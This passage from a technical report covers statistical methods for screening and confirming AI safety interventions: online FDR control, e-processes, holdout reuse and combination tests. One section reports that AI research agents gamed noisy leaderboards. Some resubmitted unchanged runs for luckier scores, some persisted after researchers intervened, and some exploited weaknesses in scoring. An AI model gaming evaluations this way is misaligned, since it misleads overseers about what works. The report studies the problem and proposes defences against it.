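The methods above need all the p-values at once. A safety team often tests new candidates every week and must decide on each before it knows how many more will come. Online methods set each candidate's threshold using the results of earlier ones.

*Online error control for platform trials* (2022) describes alpha-investing, in which the team starts with an error budget, uses part of it on each test, and regains some with each discovery. LORD is a widely used method of this type, and *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) presents an improved version, LORD++, as the online counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg.

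Suppose a team wants an FDR of at most 10% over up to 50 candidates. It starts with half of the 10% and spreads that evenly, so each candidate is tested at 0.05/50, or 0.1%. The first discovery adds the other half, also spread over 50 tests, which raises the threshold to 0.2%. Every later discovery adds the full 10%, so the threshold is 0.4% after the second and 0.6% after the third. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would use 0.2% throughout, so the online method is stricter before the first discovery, equally strict after it, and more lenient from the second onward.

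The weights don't have to be equal. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) notes that a team with a known maximum number of tests can use any weights that add up to one across those tests. Once the team has used them all, it has no weight left for further candidates. With no maximum, the weights have to shrink towards zero, and a long run without discoveries makes the thresholds very strict. Testing the most promising candidates early therefore helps.

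Other versions are designed to waste less of the budget. *SAFFRON* (2018) estimates how much of the budget has gone to useless candidates, and can make more discoveries than LORD++ when many candidates work and their effects are strong. ADDIS also discards the weakest results. A variant called ADDIS-spending controls the FWER.

The usual FDR guarantee for these methods assumes independent p-values, but a shared control makes them dependent. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) proves that the guarantee also holds for LORD and SAFFRON when the dependence is positive and local (limited to p-values close together in the sequence). A team that replaces its control answers and prompts for each batch of candidates comes much closer to meeting this condition than one that reuses the same set all year.

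### Which error rate to control

Cui and colleagues, whose paper they revised in March 2026, argue against FDR control for drug approvals because a company could manipulate it. Suppose a trial tests one drug that is certain to pass and one that is useless. If the useless drug passes, half of the approved drugs are useless. A regulator could therefore test it at a 10% error rate and still report an FDR of 5%:

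1/2 × 10% = 5%

A company could exploit this by adding to its trial a highly effective drug with little commercial value, which would make it easier for a profitable but useless drug to pass.

The definition of the FDR permits this example, but the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5% would not go that far, since its thresholds never exceed 5%. Adding candidates that are certain to pass still loosens the method considerably. With 20 useless candidates alone, an average of about 0.055 pass. Adding 20 that are certain to pass raises the average number of useless ones that pass to about 0.54, roughly ten times as many, while the FDR falls from 5% to 2.5%.

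A safety team could do this by accident if it finds one good recipe and enters ten near-copies of it. All ten may pass and loosen the threshold for the other candidates. Cui and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics, where one gene variant that causes a disease makes many neighbouring variants look significant. Entering only one recipe from each group of similar ones avoids most of the problem.

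For drug approvals, Cui and colleagues recommend keeping the FWER at 5% within the study of each drug, which may test several doses and outcomes, and making no further correction across drugs. On average, regulators would then approve five of every 100 useless drugs, regardless of how the trials are correlated or how many other drugs work. They also warn against controlling only the total error across a trial, because a company with four drugs could test the one it cares about at 17% and the other three at 1% each, which still averages 5%.

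The case for the FDR is strongest in exploratory stages, where a false positive wastes a confirmatory test. A team with money for ten such tests mainly cares how many will be wasted. The FDR measures the expected share, while the FWER counts one useless graduate among ten as just as bad as ten out of ten. Benjamini–Hochberg also adjusts to the quality of the candidates. Suppose a team uses it to screen 100 candidates at an FDR of 50%. If 10 of them work, at most half of the graduates will be useless on average, much as with the fixed 10% threshold in the earlier example. If none works, the fixed threshold produces about 10 graduates, while Benjamini–Hochberg produces none half the time.

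The two sides are largely discussing different decisions. When someone will rely on an individual result, such as a claim that a recipe reduces help with cyberattacks, the success of other recipes is no reason to accept weaker evidence for it. When choosing only which candidates to test again, the share of useless ones in the batch determines how much of the retesting is wasted. A pipeline can therefore screen with a lenient FDR limit or a fixed error rate per candidate, then control the FWER for its final claims. If a recipe is supposed to help in eight categories of harm, those eight claims need a correction too. Controlling either rate doesn't remove the bias in the graduates' measured effects, which is one reason to measure them again on new data.

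### Spending the error rate over planned looks

A team can look at results early without raising the total error rate by dividing the 5% among the looks. Using 1% at each of five looks would keep the total within 5%, but it is stricter than necessary because later looks include the data from earlier ones, so the errors overlap. A Pocock design accounts for this overlap and uses 1.58% at each of the five looks in a two-sided test. An O'Brien–Fleming design uses very little of the error rate early and keeps most of it for the end.

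| Look | p-value needed, Pocock | p-value needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0226 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0413 |
| Increase in maximum sample for 90% power | 21% | 3% |

Alpha spending generalises these designs. Before the test starts, the team chooses a curve that sets the cumulative error rate allowed at each fraction of the planned data. At each look, it calculates the threshold that brings the total up to the curve. It can move or add looks, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the results so far. If it reaches the planned maximum and finds a p-value of 0.06, it can't add another 500 prompts, because it has already used the whole 5%.

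For a screen with three or four scheduled rounds, O'Brien–Fleming thresholds are usually the least demanding way to control errors from repeated looks. They barely increase the required sample size and still allow a test to stop early when the effect is very large.

### Evidence that a team can check at any time

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that a team can check after every result. It works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the control. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each result, stakes part of their current wealth on the candidate doing better. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. If the gambler becomes wealthy, that is evidence against the null hypothesis.

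If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. For α = 5%, the gambler has to reach 20. A gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would have an expected wealth of at least 20 times the chance of getting there. Because that expected wealth can't be more than 1, the chance is at most 1/20. The bound covers the whole test, so it holds whenever the team stops and for whatever reason.

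The earlier example of paired answers, with 17 fixes and 7 new failures, makes a convenient bet, because a useless candidate would be equally likely to produce either. Suppose the gambler always stakes 40% of the current wealth on a fix. Each fix multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and each new failure multiplies it by 0.6, while prompts on which the two models agree leave it unchanged. After all 24 disagreements the wealth is

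1.4¹⁷ × 0.6⁷ = 8.5

That is well short of 20, although an ordinary one-sided sign test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.032. Even the best fixed stake chosen in hindsight, 42%, would have given only 8.6.

The right stake depends on the size of the effect, which the team doesn't know beforehand. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) averages the wealth of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%. On the 17-to-7 result, that average is 3.9. If disagreements kept splitting in the same proportion, the single gambler staking 40% would reach 20 after about 34 disagreements in total, and the five-gambler average would reach it after about 47.

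A test with a single planned look needs about 46 disagreements for 90% power against an effect of this size, so an e-process with a well-chosen stake often finishes sooner when the candidate works. But early results are sometimes unlucky, and the team must allow for a maximum sample about 40% to 50% larger to have the same 90% chance of detecting the effect. It will use that whole sample on a candidate that does nothing unless it drops the candidate early, which it can safely do at any time.

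*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that when the null and alternative hypotheses each specify an exact rate, the best possible bet gives the sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s. The gambler's wealth is then the ratio of how likely the data are under the two hypotheses. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that a valid but poorly designed e-process can have no power at all. For example, a gambler who never bets has no false positives but also never finds a good candidate.

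Like any other test of a single trained model, an e-process also can't detect a lucky seed.

### Many candidates with unplanned looks

A team that tests many candidates and checks them continually needs both kinds of correction. It can keep one e-process per candidate and raise the threshold for all of them. Suppose eight candidates have e-values (current wealth) of 200, 95, 60, 35, 6, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the team wants a 5% error rate.

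With a Bonferroni correction, a candidate needs an e-value of 8/0.05 = 160, so one passes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a counterpart of Holm's method for e-values in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. This method sets the threshold at 20 plus the total shortfall of the candidates below 20. Here the shortfalls are 14, 18, 19.5 and 19.9, so the threshold is 91.4 and two candidates pass.

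For the FDR, the counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg is called e-BH. *On the Robustness of Bandit Multiple Testing* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) gives its rule. The candidate ranked k needs an e-value of at least 8/(0.05 × k), which is 160 for the top candidate, 80 for the next, then 53 and 40. The team finds the lowest-ranked candidate that meets its threshold and passes it together with all those above it. Three pass here. The e-BH guarantee holds for any correlation between the candidates, unlike the standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg. This is useful when candidates share prompts, a control and an adaptive rule for choosing which to test next.

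A team can also combine FDR control with adaptive sampling, as Jamieson and Jain do in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control* (2018). Jamieson (2017), in *FDR Control with Adaptive Sequential Experimental Design*, describes a version with a control for online experiments. For each candidate, the algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the difference from the control that is valid at all times, and converts it into a p-value. It repeats these steps:

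1. Apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the current p-values and declare the candidates that pass.
2. Among the rest, sample the candidate whose interval extends furthest from zero, since it could still have the largest effect.
3. Sample the control too if it has fewer results than the most-sampled remaining candidate.

The FDR guarantee doesn't depend on how the algorithm chooses what to sample, so a team can change the sampling rule without redoing the error calculation.

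By Jamieson's rough formula, the number of samples needed to detect an effect is proportional to one over its square. If a team samples every candidate equally, each needs as many samples as the one with the smallest real effect. If it stops sampling good candidates once they are declared effective, those with larger effects need fewer samples, but the useless ones still need the full number. Suppose 4 of 40 recipes work, with gains of 20, 10, 10 and 5 points. Stopping early on the good ones then saves only about 6% of the total, because the 36 useless recipes use most of the samples. Jamieson's simulations, with up to 11 candidates, are consistent with this. When all the good candidates had similar effects, stopping early on them was hardly better than equal sampling, while the bandit methods, which concentrate on promising candidates, did better than both.

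Zhou and Liu extend this kind of method to data in which a small share of the measurements is wrong, as when a judge misgrades some answers at random. The method keeps the FDR under control, but the proof that it will find the good candidates requires very large effects. If 1% of measurements are wrong, the effect has to exceed 1.4 standard deviations. For a model that gives harmful answers to 30% of requests, the rate would have to fall by over 60 percentage points, which is impossible. In simulations the method found much smaller effects than the proof requires, but a safety team can't rely on the proof for effects of that size.

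### Choosing settings that meet a fixed standard

Sometimes a team wants to guarantee an absolute level, such as an attack success rate below 10%, instead of an improvement over the control. Learn-then-test does this for a set of candidate settings by testing, for each one, the null hypothesis that its failure rate is too high, and correcting for the number of settings. Its main drawback, according to *Conformal Calibration* (2025), is that it has to evaluate every setting in one batch, even the obviously bad ones.

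*Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, published in 2025, replaces the batch with rounds of testing. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) sets out the algorithm. Each setting's e-process starts at 1. In each round, the team chooses which settings to test, using any rule based on past results, and updates their e-processes. It then certifies the settings that pass the chosen correction. To control the FDR, it uses e-BH. To control the FWER, it computes a p-value for each setting that stays valid at all times, by dividing one by the highest value the e-process has reached, and then applies a method such as Holm's. The team can stop when it has enough certified settings or runs out of money.

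For the 10% limit on attack success, one possible bet multiplies a setting's wealth by 1.08 for each harmless answer and by 0.28 for each harmful one. This bet is fair at a true rate of exactly 10%, since 0.9 × 1.08 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 1. A single setting passes at the 5% level when its wealth reaches 20, which takes 39 harmless answers in a row. Each harmful answer along the way raises the number of harmless ones needed by about 17. With 40 settings and a Bonferroni correction, the wealth has to reach 800. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes 87 harmless answers in a row, roughly twice as many as for a single setting.

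In experiments on choosing prompts for language models and policies for reinforcement learning, *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* matched the batch method's performance with far fewer testing rounds.

### Sequential evaluation of language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models. Khosravi and Huo measured how much repeated looks increase errors in a leaderboard. They simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned look, the same methods produced errors in less than 4% of runs. The e-process method produced errors in 1.6% of runs, even with 200 looks.

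Their method can also stop testing each model as soon as its status is clear, which is close to what a screen does. They used it to find the top three of 395 models from existing results on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. This took only 6.2% of the answers in a full evaluation, because most models were clearly outside the top three. When they started with only the 20 best models, it took 31%. Stopping early can therefore save a screen a lot of testing when many candidates are hopeless, but not when they are all about equally good. Halfway through each benchmark, the method could confirm half of the true differences among the top 20 models on MMLU but none on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

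The error guarantee seems to reduce power only slightly if the team waits for more data. At a planned look halfway through, the e-process method confirmed at least as many differences as the best standard method on five of six benchmarks. At earlier planned looks, the standard methods confirmed more. The e-process method requires a fixed list of models and a random order of questions, so a team can't add a new candidate partway through or choose the questions adaptively.

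To study the noise between repeated runs of the same benchmark, Gao and colleagues ran ten models 20 times each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20. The differences all involved three closely matched models. Their method confirmed 41 of the 45 pairwise differences after two full runs, while the next-fastest method with the same guarantee needed six.

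E-process methods can fail when the evaluation set doesn't match their assumptions. In simulations, one method that treats questions as an independent stream falsely declared differences when one model was better on some questions and worse on others, or when the answers within a dialogue were related. Gao and colleagues avoid this by grouping related questions into blocks and betting on each block in proportion to its share of the benchmark. If a safety team has eight categories of similar prompts, betting on each prompt as if it were independent could give the team far too much confidence. Different random seeds don't guarantee independent runs either, since the runs may share a cache or a provider's internal state.

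Other work tries to reduce the number of answers needed by choosing the most informative questions. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's average score and stops when the interval is narrow enough. It uses a cheaper model to predict the results of the questions not yet graded, and it reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded samples than competing methods. The target model still has to answer every question in the pool, so the method reduces only the grading, which matters much more when people grade the answers than when a cheap AI judge does. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the results of earlier models to decide which questions to ask a new one. On some datasets, picking questions at random worked better than their adaptive rules.

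Zhou, Vossler and colleagues address a problem closer to safety work. An auditor searches for a failure mode, defined as a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total and on which the system performs below a set standard. The auditor can choose each new test case based on the results so far. One e-process measures the evidence that the system fails somewhere. A second measures the evidence that the auditor's search has not found a failure mode, and it starts only after a set number of tests because the auditor might still find one.

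In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed 15 to 25 test cases to prove that the system failed. The researchers then audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a standard of 83% agreement, an adaptive auditor that didn't know the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones and detected the failure.

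Less capable auditors, including a fixed plan that sampled evenly from the known groups, often passed systems that had a real weakness. Passing such an audit shows only that this particular search found nothing. The same is true of a guardrail check on a recipe. If the team tests for needless refusals with a few hundred generic questions, the recipe can pass a valid statistical test on those questions even if it now refuses half of all questions about medication.

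## How reusing an evaluation set produces false graduates

A held-out set scores a candidate fairly only if the candidate doesn't depend on which prompts are in the set. Suppose a team scores ten recipes on 200 held-out requests, sees that the recipes with more refusal examples did best, and builds ten more recipes that also have more refusal examples. The team never trains on the requests, but it has used them for tuning, because the second batch depends on the first batch's scores and therefore on which 200 requests happened to be in the set. If the pattern in the first batch was luck, it will probably reappear in the second, because both batches are scored on the same requests.

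### The best of many useless candidates

The winner's curse arises even without tuning, and it grows with the number of candidates. The table shows the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the corresponding expected largest measured gain among k useless candidates when each gain has a standard error of 3 points.

| Useless candidates scored | Expected best, in standard errors | Expected best gain | Chance that at least one passes a 2.5% test |
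|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points | 22% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 points | 72% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 7.9 points | 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 points | over 99.9% |

On average, the best of 150 useless recipes will seem to cut an attack success rate from 30% to about 22%. If the team chose all 150 in advance, a Bonferroni correction accounts for picking the best one. At a one-sided 5% level, it requires a drop of 3.4 standard errors, or about 10 points.

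The count has to include every score that could have won, including re-runs of the same candidate. Suppose the 3 points of noise come entirely from training and sampling, so each re-run draws new noise. Running one unchanged recipe ten times and keeping the best score then raises the recorded gain by 4.6 points on average. Averaging the ten scores instead reduces the standard error from 3 points to just under 1.

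### Why a correction for a fixed list is not enough

A correction for 150 tests assumes that the team chose all 150 candidates before seeing any results. If the team picks each candidate based on earlier scores, the correction would have to cover every candidate the team might have tried under any possible sequence of scores, which is far more than 150.

Suppose a team tries 50 small changes to a recipe, all useless, and scores each on the same 1,000 prompts. Each change alters the model's answers on a different 16 prompts and is as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one. The best single change appears to gain about 0.9 points. The team then combines the 20 or so changes that seemed to help. The combined recipe gains nearly 8 points on the same prompts but, on average, nothing on new ones. The gain on the original prompts is more than four standard errors, so the recipe passes even with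 a Bonferroni correction for all 51 tests.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the same effect with random data. The researchers generated 10,000 variables and a yes-or-no label unrelated to any of them, then split the data into a training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples each. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on the holdout. The best of 10,000 useless classifiers fixed in advance would have scored about 52%.

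*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how quickly the error can grow on a leaderboard that returns precise scores. With n examples and k submissions, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n) if the submissions are fixed in advance, but it can grow as √(k/n) if they respond to earlier scores. Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the error by about 1.7 in the first case and 10 in the second.

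### How much overfitting researchers find

The second rate is a worst case that ordinary research doesn't seem to approach. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two earlier studies. In one, researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. In the other, researchers compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, and found little substantial overfitting.

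Bertran and colleagues then gave Claude agents eight machine learning tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of scored attempts on each. Scores on the reused validation set stayed close to scores on a hidden holdout. The agents overfitted only when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints in those runs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

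This should reassure a safety team only a little, because the validation sets in those eight tasks had at least 5,000 examples. The safety benchmarks that Anthropic's agents optimised, described below, average around 200 examples. A rate measured on 200 examples has a standard error five times as large as one measured on 5,000, so luck has a much larger effect on which candidate wins.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) also found noise to be the main problem. The team built a research agent at Meta that competes in past Kaggle competitions. When the agent chose its own data splits and reported its own scores, performance peaked early and then declined as the search continued. Earlier work had attributed this decline to overfitting, but it disappeared when Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the splits, hid the labels and scored every candidate externally. They conclude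 that lucky splits and faulty evaluation code had been promoting bad solutions.

### What AI research agents do with a noisy score

An agent told to maximise a score can also exploit the noise on purpose. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the Anthropic study discussed earlier, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that their monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. Of these, 26 were unchanged re-runs submitted in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described the process as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one lucky re-run, of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none of the re-runs became a method that the study reports.

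The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The winner's curse also affects honest search. The study's largest gains are too big to be luck, but luck could easily account for the order of the leading methods.

In the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In the extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this.

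Part of the gain from picking the best seed is real. Suppose true performance varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points and the test adds an error of 2.4 points, as in the earlier example. The best of ten models will appear 5.9 points better than the recipe's average. About 3.6 of those points are a real advantage of that model, and 2.3 are test noise. If the team deploys that exact model, it keeps the 3.6 points. If its claim is about the recipe, the whole 5.9 points will disappear on average when someone retrains with a new seed and tests on new prompts.

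In the first of three case studies published by Arcadia Impact, which runs teams of four to six Claude agents on alignment research tasks, the agents had to teach a model some artificial concepts. One agent concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. The researcher in charge had judged every agent's work valuable, and the team discovered the behaviour only by questioning the agents during the run. The agent explained that its best submission would count, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

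In another run, agents wrote a blog post that AI judges graded. The same text scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, and all the agents eventually began resubmitting unchanged text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, altered the scoring weights and supplied a different draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. A repeat with another model and no interventions had a similar result. In the most successful of the three tasks, the agents reached the maximum score immediately and then built harder tests for themselves.

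Three case studies can't show how common this is, and Arcadia Impact notes that fixing the blog post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged the behaviour. But all these leaderboards kept the best of several noisy scores, which rewards repeated attempts. Agents in the two Anthropic studies also tried to exploit weaknesses in the data or the scoring system, and statistical corrections do not address that.

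### One score per candidate, averaged over new seeds

The simplest remedy is to score each candidate only once. Before scoring, the team records the candidate's code, data, prompts and settings under one identifier. If anyone submits the same candidate again, the evaluator returns the stored score. The team also decides beforehand which failures, such as a crashed training run, justify another attempt. Chen and colleagues' system did part of this by freezing a written description of each method before any result existed and requiring new approval after any change to the code.

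This rule gives each registered candidate only one chance, so the team can count the chances and correct for them. It doesn't remove the bias from taking the best candidate, or the effect of earlier scores on later designs. A good candidate with an unlucky score gets no second try. An agent can also get around the rule by registering a trivially edited copy of a candidate, so the team should group near-duplicates and average their scores.

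For training recipes, the team can also average over several seeds. The evaluator picks the seeds after the candidate is frozen, trains a model with each and averages all the results, including the bad ones. With the noise assumed above, three seeds reduce the expected best result among 150 useless recipes from about 10 points to 8. Training takes three times as much compute, and most of the remaining noise comes from the prompts, which new seeds don't change.

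Bertran and colleagues tested a stronger form of replication. They summarised each method in a short prompt and gave it to a new agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation set or the original code. In ordinary runs, a new agent given a 32-token summary came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. In the runs designed to cause overfitting, replication from 128-token summaries failed at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. The check works well for detecting gross overfitting, since those 38 checkpoints had gaps of more than 10%. It would be much less reliable for detecting a lucky gain of a few points, and it requires rebuilding every method.

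### Limits on the number of submissions

Tightening a cap on submissions only slowly lowers the best score expected by chance. With a standard error of 3 points, cutting submissions from 150 to 50 lowers the expected measured gain of the best-scoring useless candidate from 7.9 points to 6.7. Halving the 7.9-point gain would require a cap of about seven submissions.

Wen and colleagues also found that a cap on submissions stopped their agents from gaming scores only when it was extremely tight, at around 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of search. A cap that tight removes most of the benefit of agents that can try hundreds of ideas. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still gamed the scores. Looser caps therefore save money but give little protection against false graduates.

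### Revealing less about each score

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, limits what each submission reveals. The evaluator follows three steps:

1. Score the new candidate privately.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a set margin, publish its score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. This becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

The team learns almost nothing from a submission that doesn't clearly improve on the current best, so it can't use small random differences to guide the next design. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3), however the team chooses its k submissions. A second version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference between the new candidate and the current best. This is a lenient test, at roughly the 15% level, and they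 describe its use as mainly heuristic.

They tested this second version with a deliberate attack on a set of 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard's error grew large as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's system, so it lost little useful information there.

Bertran and colleagues use an even stricter version, which tells the agent only whether a candidate beat the previous best. Their proof shows how limited feedback restores the logic of a fixed list. If the agent sees nothing from the validation set except a string of yes and no answers, each possible string leads to one predetermined next candidate, once the training data and seeds are fixed. With 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can occur in about 14 million different patterns. That is a long list, but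 it is finite and fixed in advance, so an ordinary correction works. If N is the number of patterns, n the number of examples and δ the error rate allowed for that improvement, the measured rate is within

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For seven improvements that share a 5% error rate, and 5,000 examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first and 4.7 for the seventh. If the agent saw exact scores instead, the same argument would give a margin of more than 20 points after 50 submissions.

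On all eight tasks, the one-bit agents found models at least as good as those found by agents that saw full scores. Restricting feedback to one bit may therefore reduce search quality only slightly when good ideas produce large gains and the validation set is big. On a set of 200 prompts, however, the guaranteed margins are 12 points for the first improvement and 23 for the seventh. A sharper calculation can narrow them by up to half when rates are near 0% or 100%, but they remain too wide to confirm most safety interventions. The one-bit version also requires no minimum gain, so a luckier re-run still counts as an improvement. Fifty submissions of equally useless candidates will produce four or five "improvements" on average, counting the first.

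Both versions are better for finding one winner than for promoting several candidates, because they reveal almost nothing about the runners-up. The evaluator can keep the full scores private and use them to choose graduates at the end, but the guarantee for the published best score does not cover the other scores.

The problem gets worse when several agents each use a separate Ladder and pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant holds M accounts, the amount of data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. Five such agents could need about five times as many prompts as one agent. Having all the agents share a single Ladder avoids this increase.

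### Holdouts protected by noise

Dwork and colleagues propose a holdout that the team can query only through a program called Thresholdout. The team works freely with an open set of examples, and the program holds a second set drawn from the same source. For each query, the program compares the candidate's average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns only the score on the open set. If they differ by more, the candidate has probably overfitted to the open set. The program then returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

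The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any single record. If the answers barely depend on any one example, the team can't tune its candidates to the examples in the holdout. In the random-data experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported the classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a real relation to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

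In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the proof are a serious obstacle for small sets. Its formula requires more than 5 million examples to answer 100 queries to within 5 points, with a 5% chance of any error, even with a budget of one overfitted candidate. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and much weaker settings worked in their experiments with 10,000 examples. For a team with 200 prompts, the proof would offer no guarantee, and there is little evidence that the method works at that size.

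*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a related method that returns only yes or no and can test a wider range of hypotheses. Researchers search for ideas in a separate exploration set and use the holdout only to check them before publication.

### Separate sets for tuning, choosing and confirming

A team can do without most of this theory by using three sets. It uses the tuning set to score interventions during the search. Once the search ends, it uses the choosing set, hidden until then, to pick among the leaders. It doesn't open the confirming set until it has made its choice.

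Chen and colleagues used this arrangement for their final tests. Agents optimised their methods on three to five benchmarks for each type of failure. The researchers then took the leading methods, picked the one that scored highest on a held-out benchmark, and tested it with Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents scenarios and converses with the model in them. Nobody had used the Petri results to choose a method, so the selection did not bias them.

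The evaluation set used to choose a candidate can't also be used to confirm it. If five leading candidates are equally good and their scores on that set have a standard error of 3 points, the top scorer will appear about 3.5 points better than it is, on average. If one candidate is then frozen and tested once on the sealed set, the nominal error rate holds without any correction for the earlier search, however many candidates it involved.

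Using separate sets leaves less data for each purpose. If a team with 1,000 prompts uses 600 for tuning and 200 for each of the other two purposes, the standard error of a 30% failure rate is 3.2 points on the confirming set, compared with 1.4 on all 1,000. Hambardzumyan and colleagues held back 20% of their training data, half to guide the search and half for the final selection. Their evaluation protocol as a whole still improved the agent's average rank against human competitors by 13 percentile points after 24 hours and 18 after 72. Most of that gain came from fixed, external scoring, because choosing the final solution on the unseen set was only marginally better than choosing it on the set that had guided the search.

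Splitting one collection into three doesn't protect against the shared errors described earlier, such as a judge that misreads a recipe's style at every stage. Wen and colleagues concluded from their agents' behaviour that ideas found by automated search need testing on entirely held-out datasets. In two of their three stages, Chen and colleagues likewise used material unlike that in the stage before.

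Reuse also makes a confirming set less reliable. If a graduate fails and the team revises it in light of the result, the revised design depends partly on that set, so it needs to be tested on new prompts. A team that expects several rounds of confirmation should therefore divide its sealed prompts into separate batches at the start and open one per round.

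## Confirming a graduate on new evidence

After the confirmatory stage, the team has results for each graduate from both the screen and the new test. It can judge the graduate by the new results alone or combine the two. Combining them uses more data, but the team then has to correct for the winner's curse in the screening results.

### The combination test

Suppose a team screens five recipes against a control, with equal numbers of answers, and takes only the best one to a confirmatory test. That recipe beats the control by 2.0 standard errors in the screen and by 1.5 in the confirmatory test. The confirmatory results alone give a one-sided p-value of 0.067, which is not significant at the 5% level.

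A combination test calculates a separate p-value for each stage and then merges the two:

1. For the screen, find the probability that the best of five useless recipes would gain at least 2.0 standard errors. Dunnett's method gives 0.084, compared with 0.023 for a single recipe chosen in advance.
2. For the confirmatory stage, use the ordinary p-value of 0.067.
3. Convert both p-values to z-scores, the points on a standard normal curve that have those probabilities above them. These are 1.38 and 1.50.
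4. Multiply each z-score by a weight and add the results. The team must choose the weights beforehand, and their squares must add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.71, the sum is 2.03 and the combined p-value is 0.021.

The recipe now passes. If several recipes go on to the second stage, each must pass a joint test of this kind for every group of recipes that includes it.

*Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021) traces the method to Bauer in 1989 and explains why it controls the error rate. If a candidate is useless, its second-stage result is independent of its first-stage result, even if the team used the screen's results to redesign the second stage. The team can therefore double the number of new prompts after a disappointing screen, as long as it keeps the original weights.

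The method also allows a team to stop after the first stage. For a single candidate, the team confirms it at once if the first p-value is at most α₁ and drops it if the p-value is above α₀. Otherwise it runs the second stage and confirms the candidate if the product of the two p-values is at most c. The total error rate is

α₁ + c × ln(α₀/α₁)

With α₁ = 1.02%, α₀ = 50% and c = 0.38%, this comes to 2.5%.

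### The selective test

A selective test considers only hypothetical repeats of the screen in which the same recipe was chosen, and calculates how often a useless recipe would do this well in those repeats. Gao, Ye and Zhao (2026), in *On marginal and conditional error in adaptive clinical trials*, give a version for normally distributed results. When one of several candidates goes on and all groups are the same size, their formula simplifies to

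p = [1 − Φ(W)] / [1 − Φ(W − 2√2 × g)]

Here W is the pooled score, the sum of the two stages' z-scores divided by √2, and g is the winner's lead over the runner-up in the screen, in standard errors. In the example, W is 2.47. If the runner-up scored 1.2, the lead is 0.8 and the calculation is

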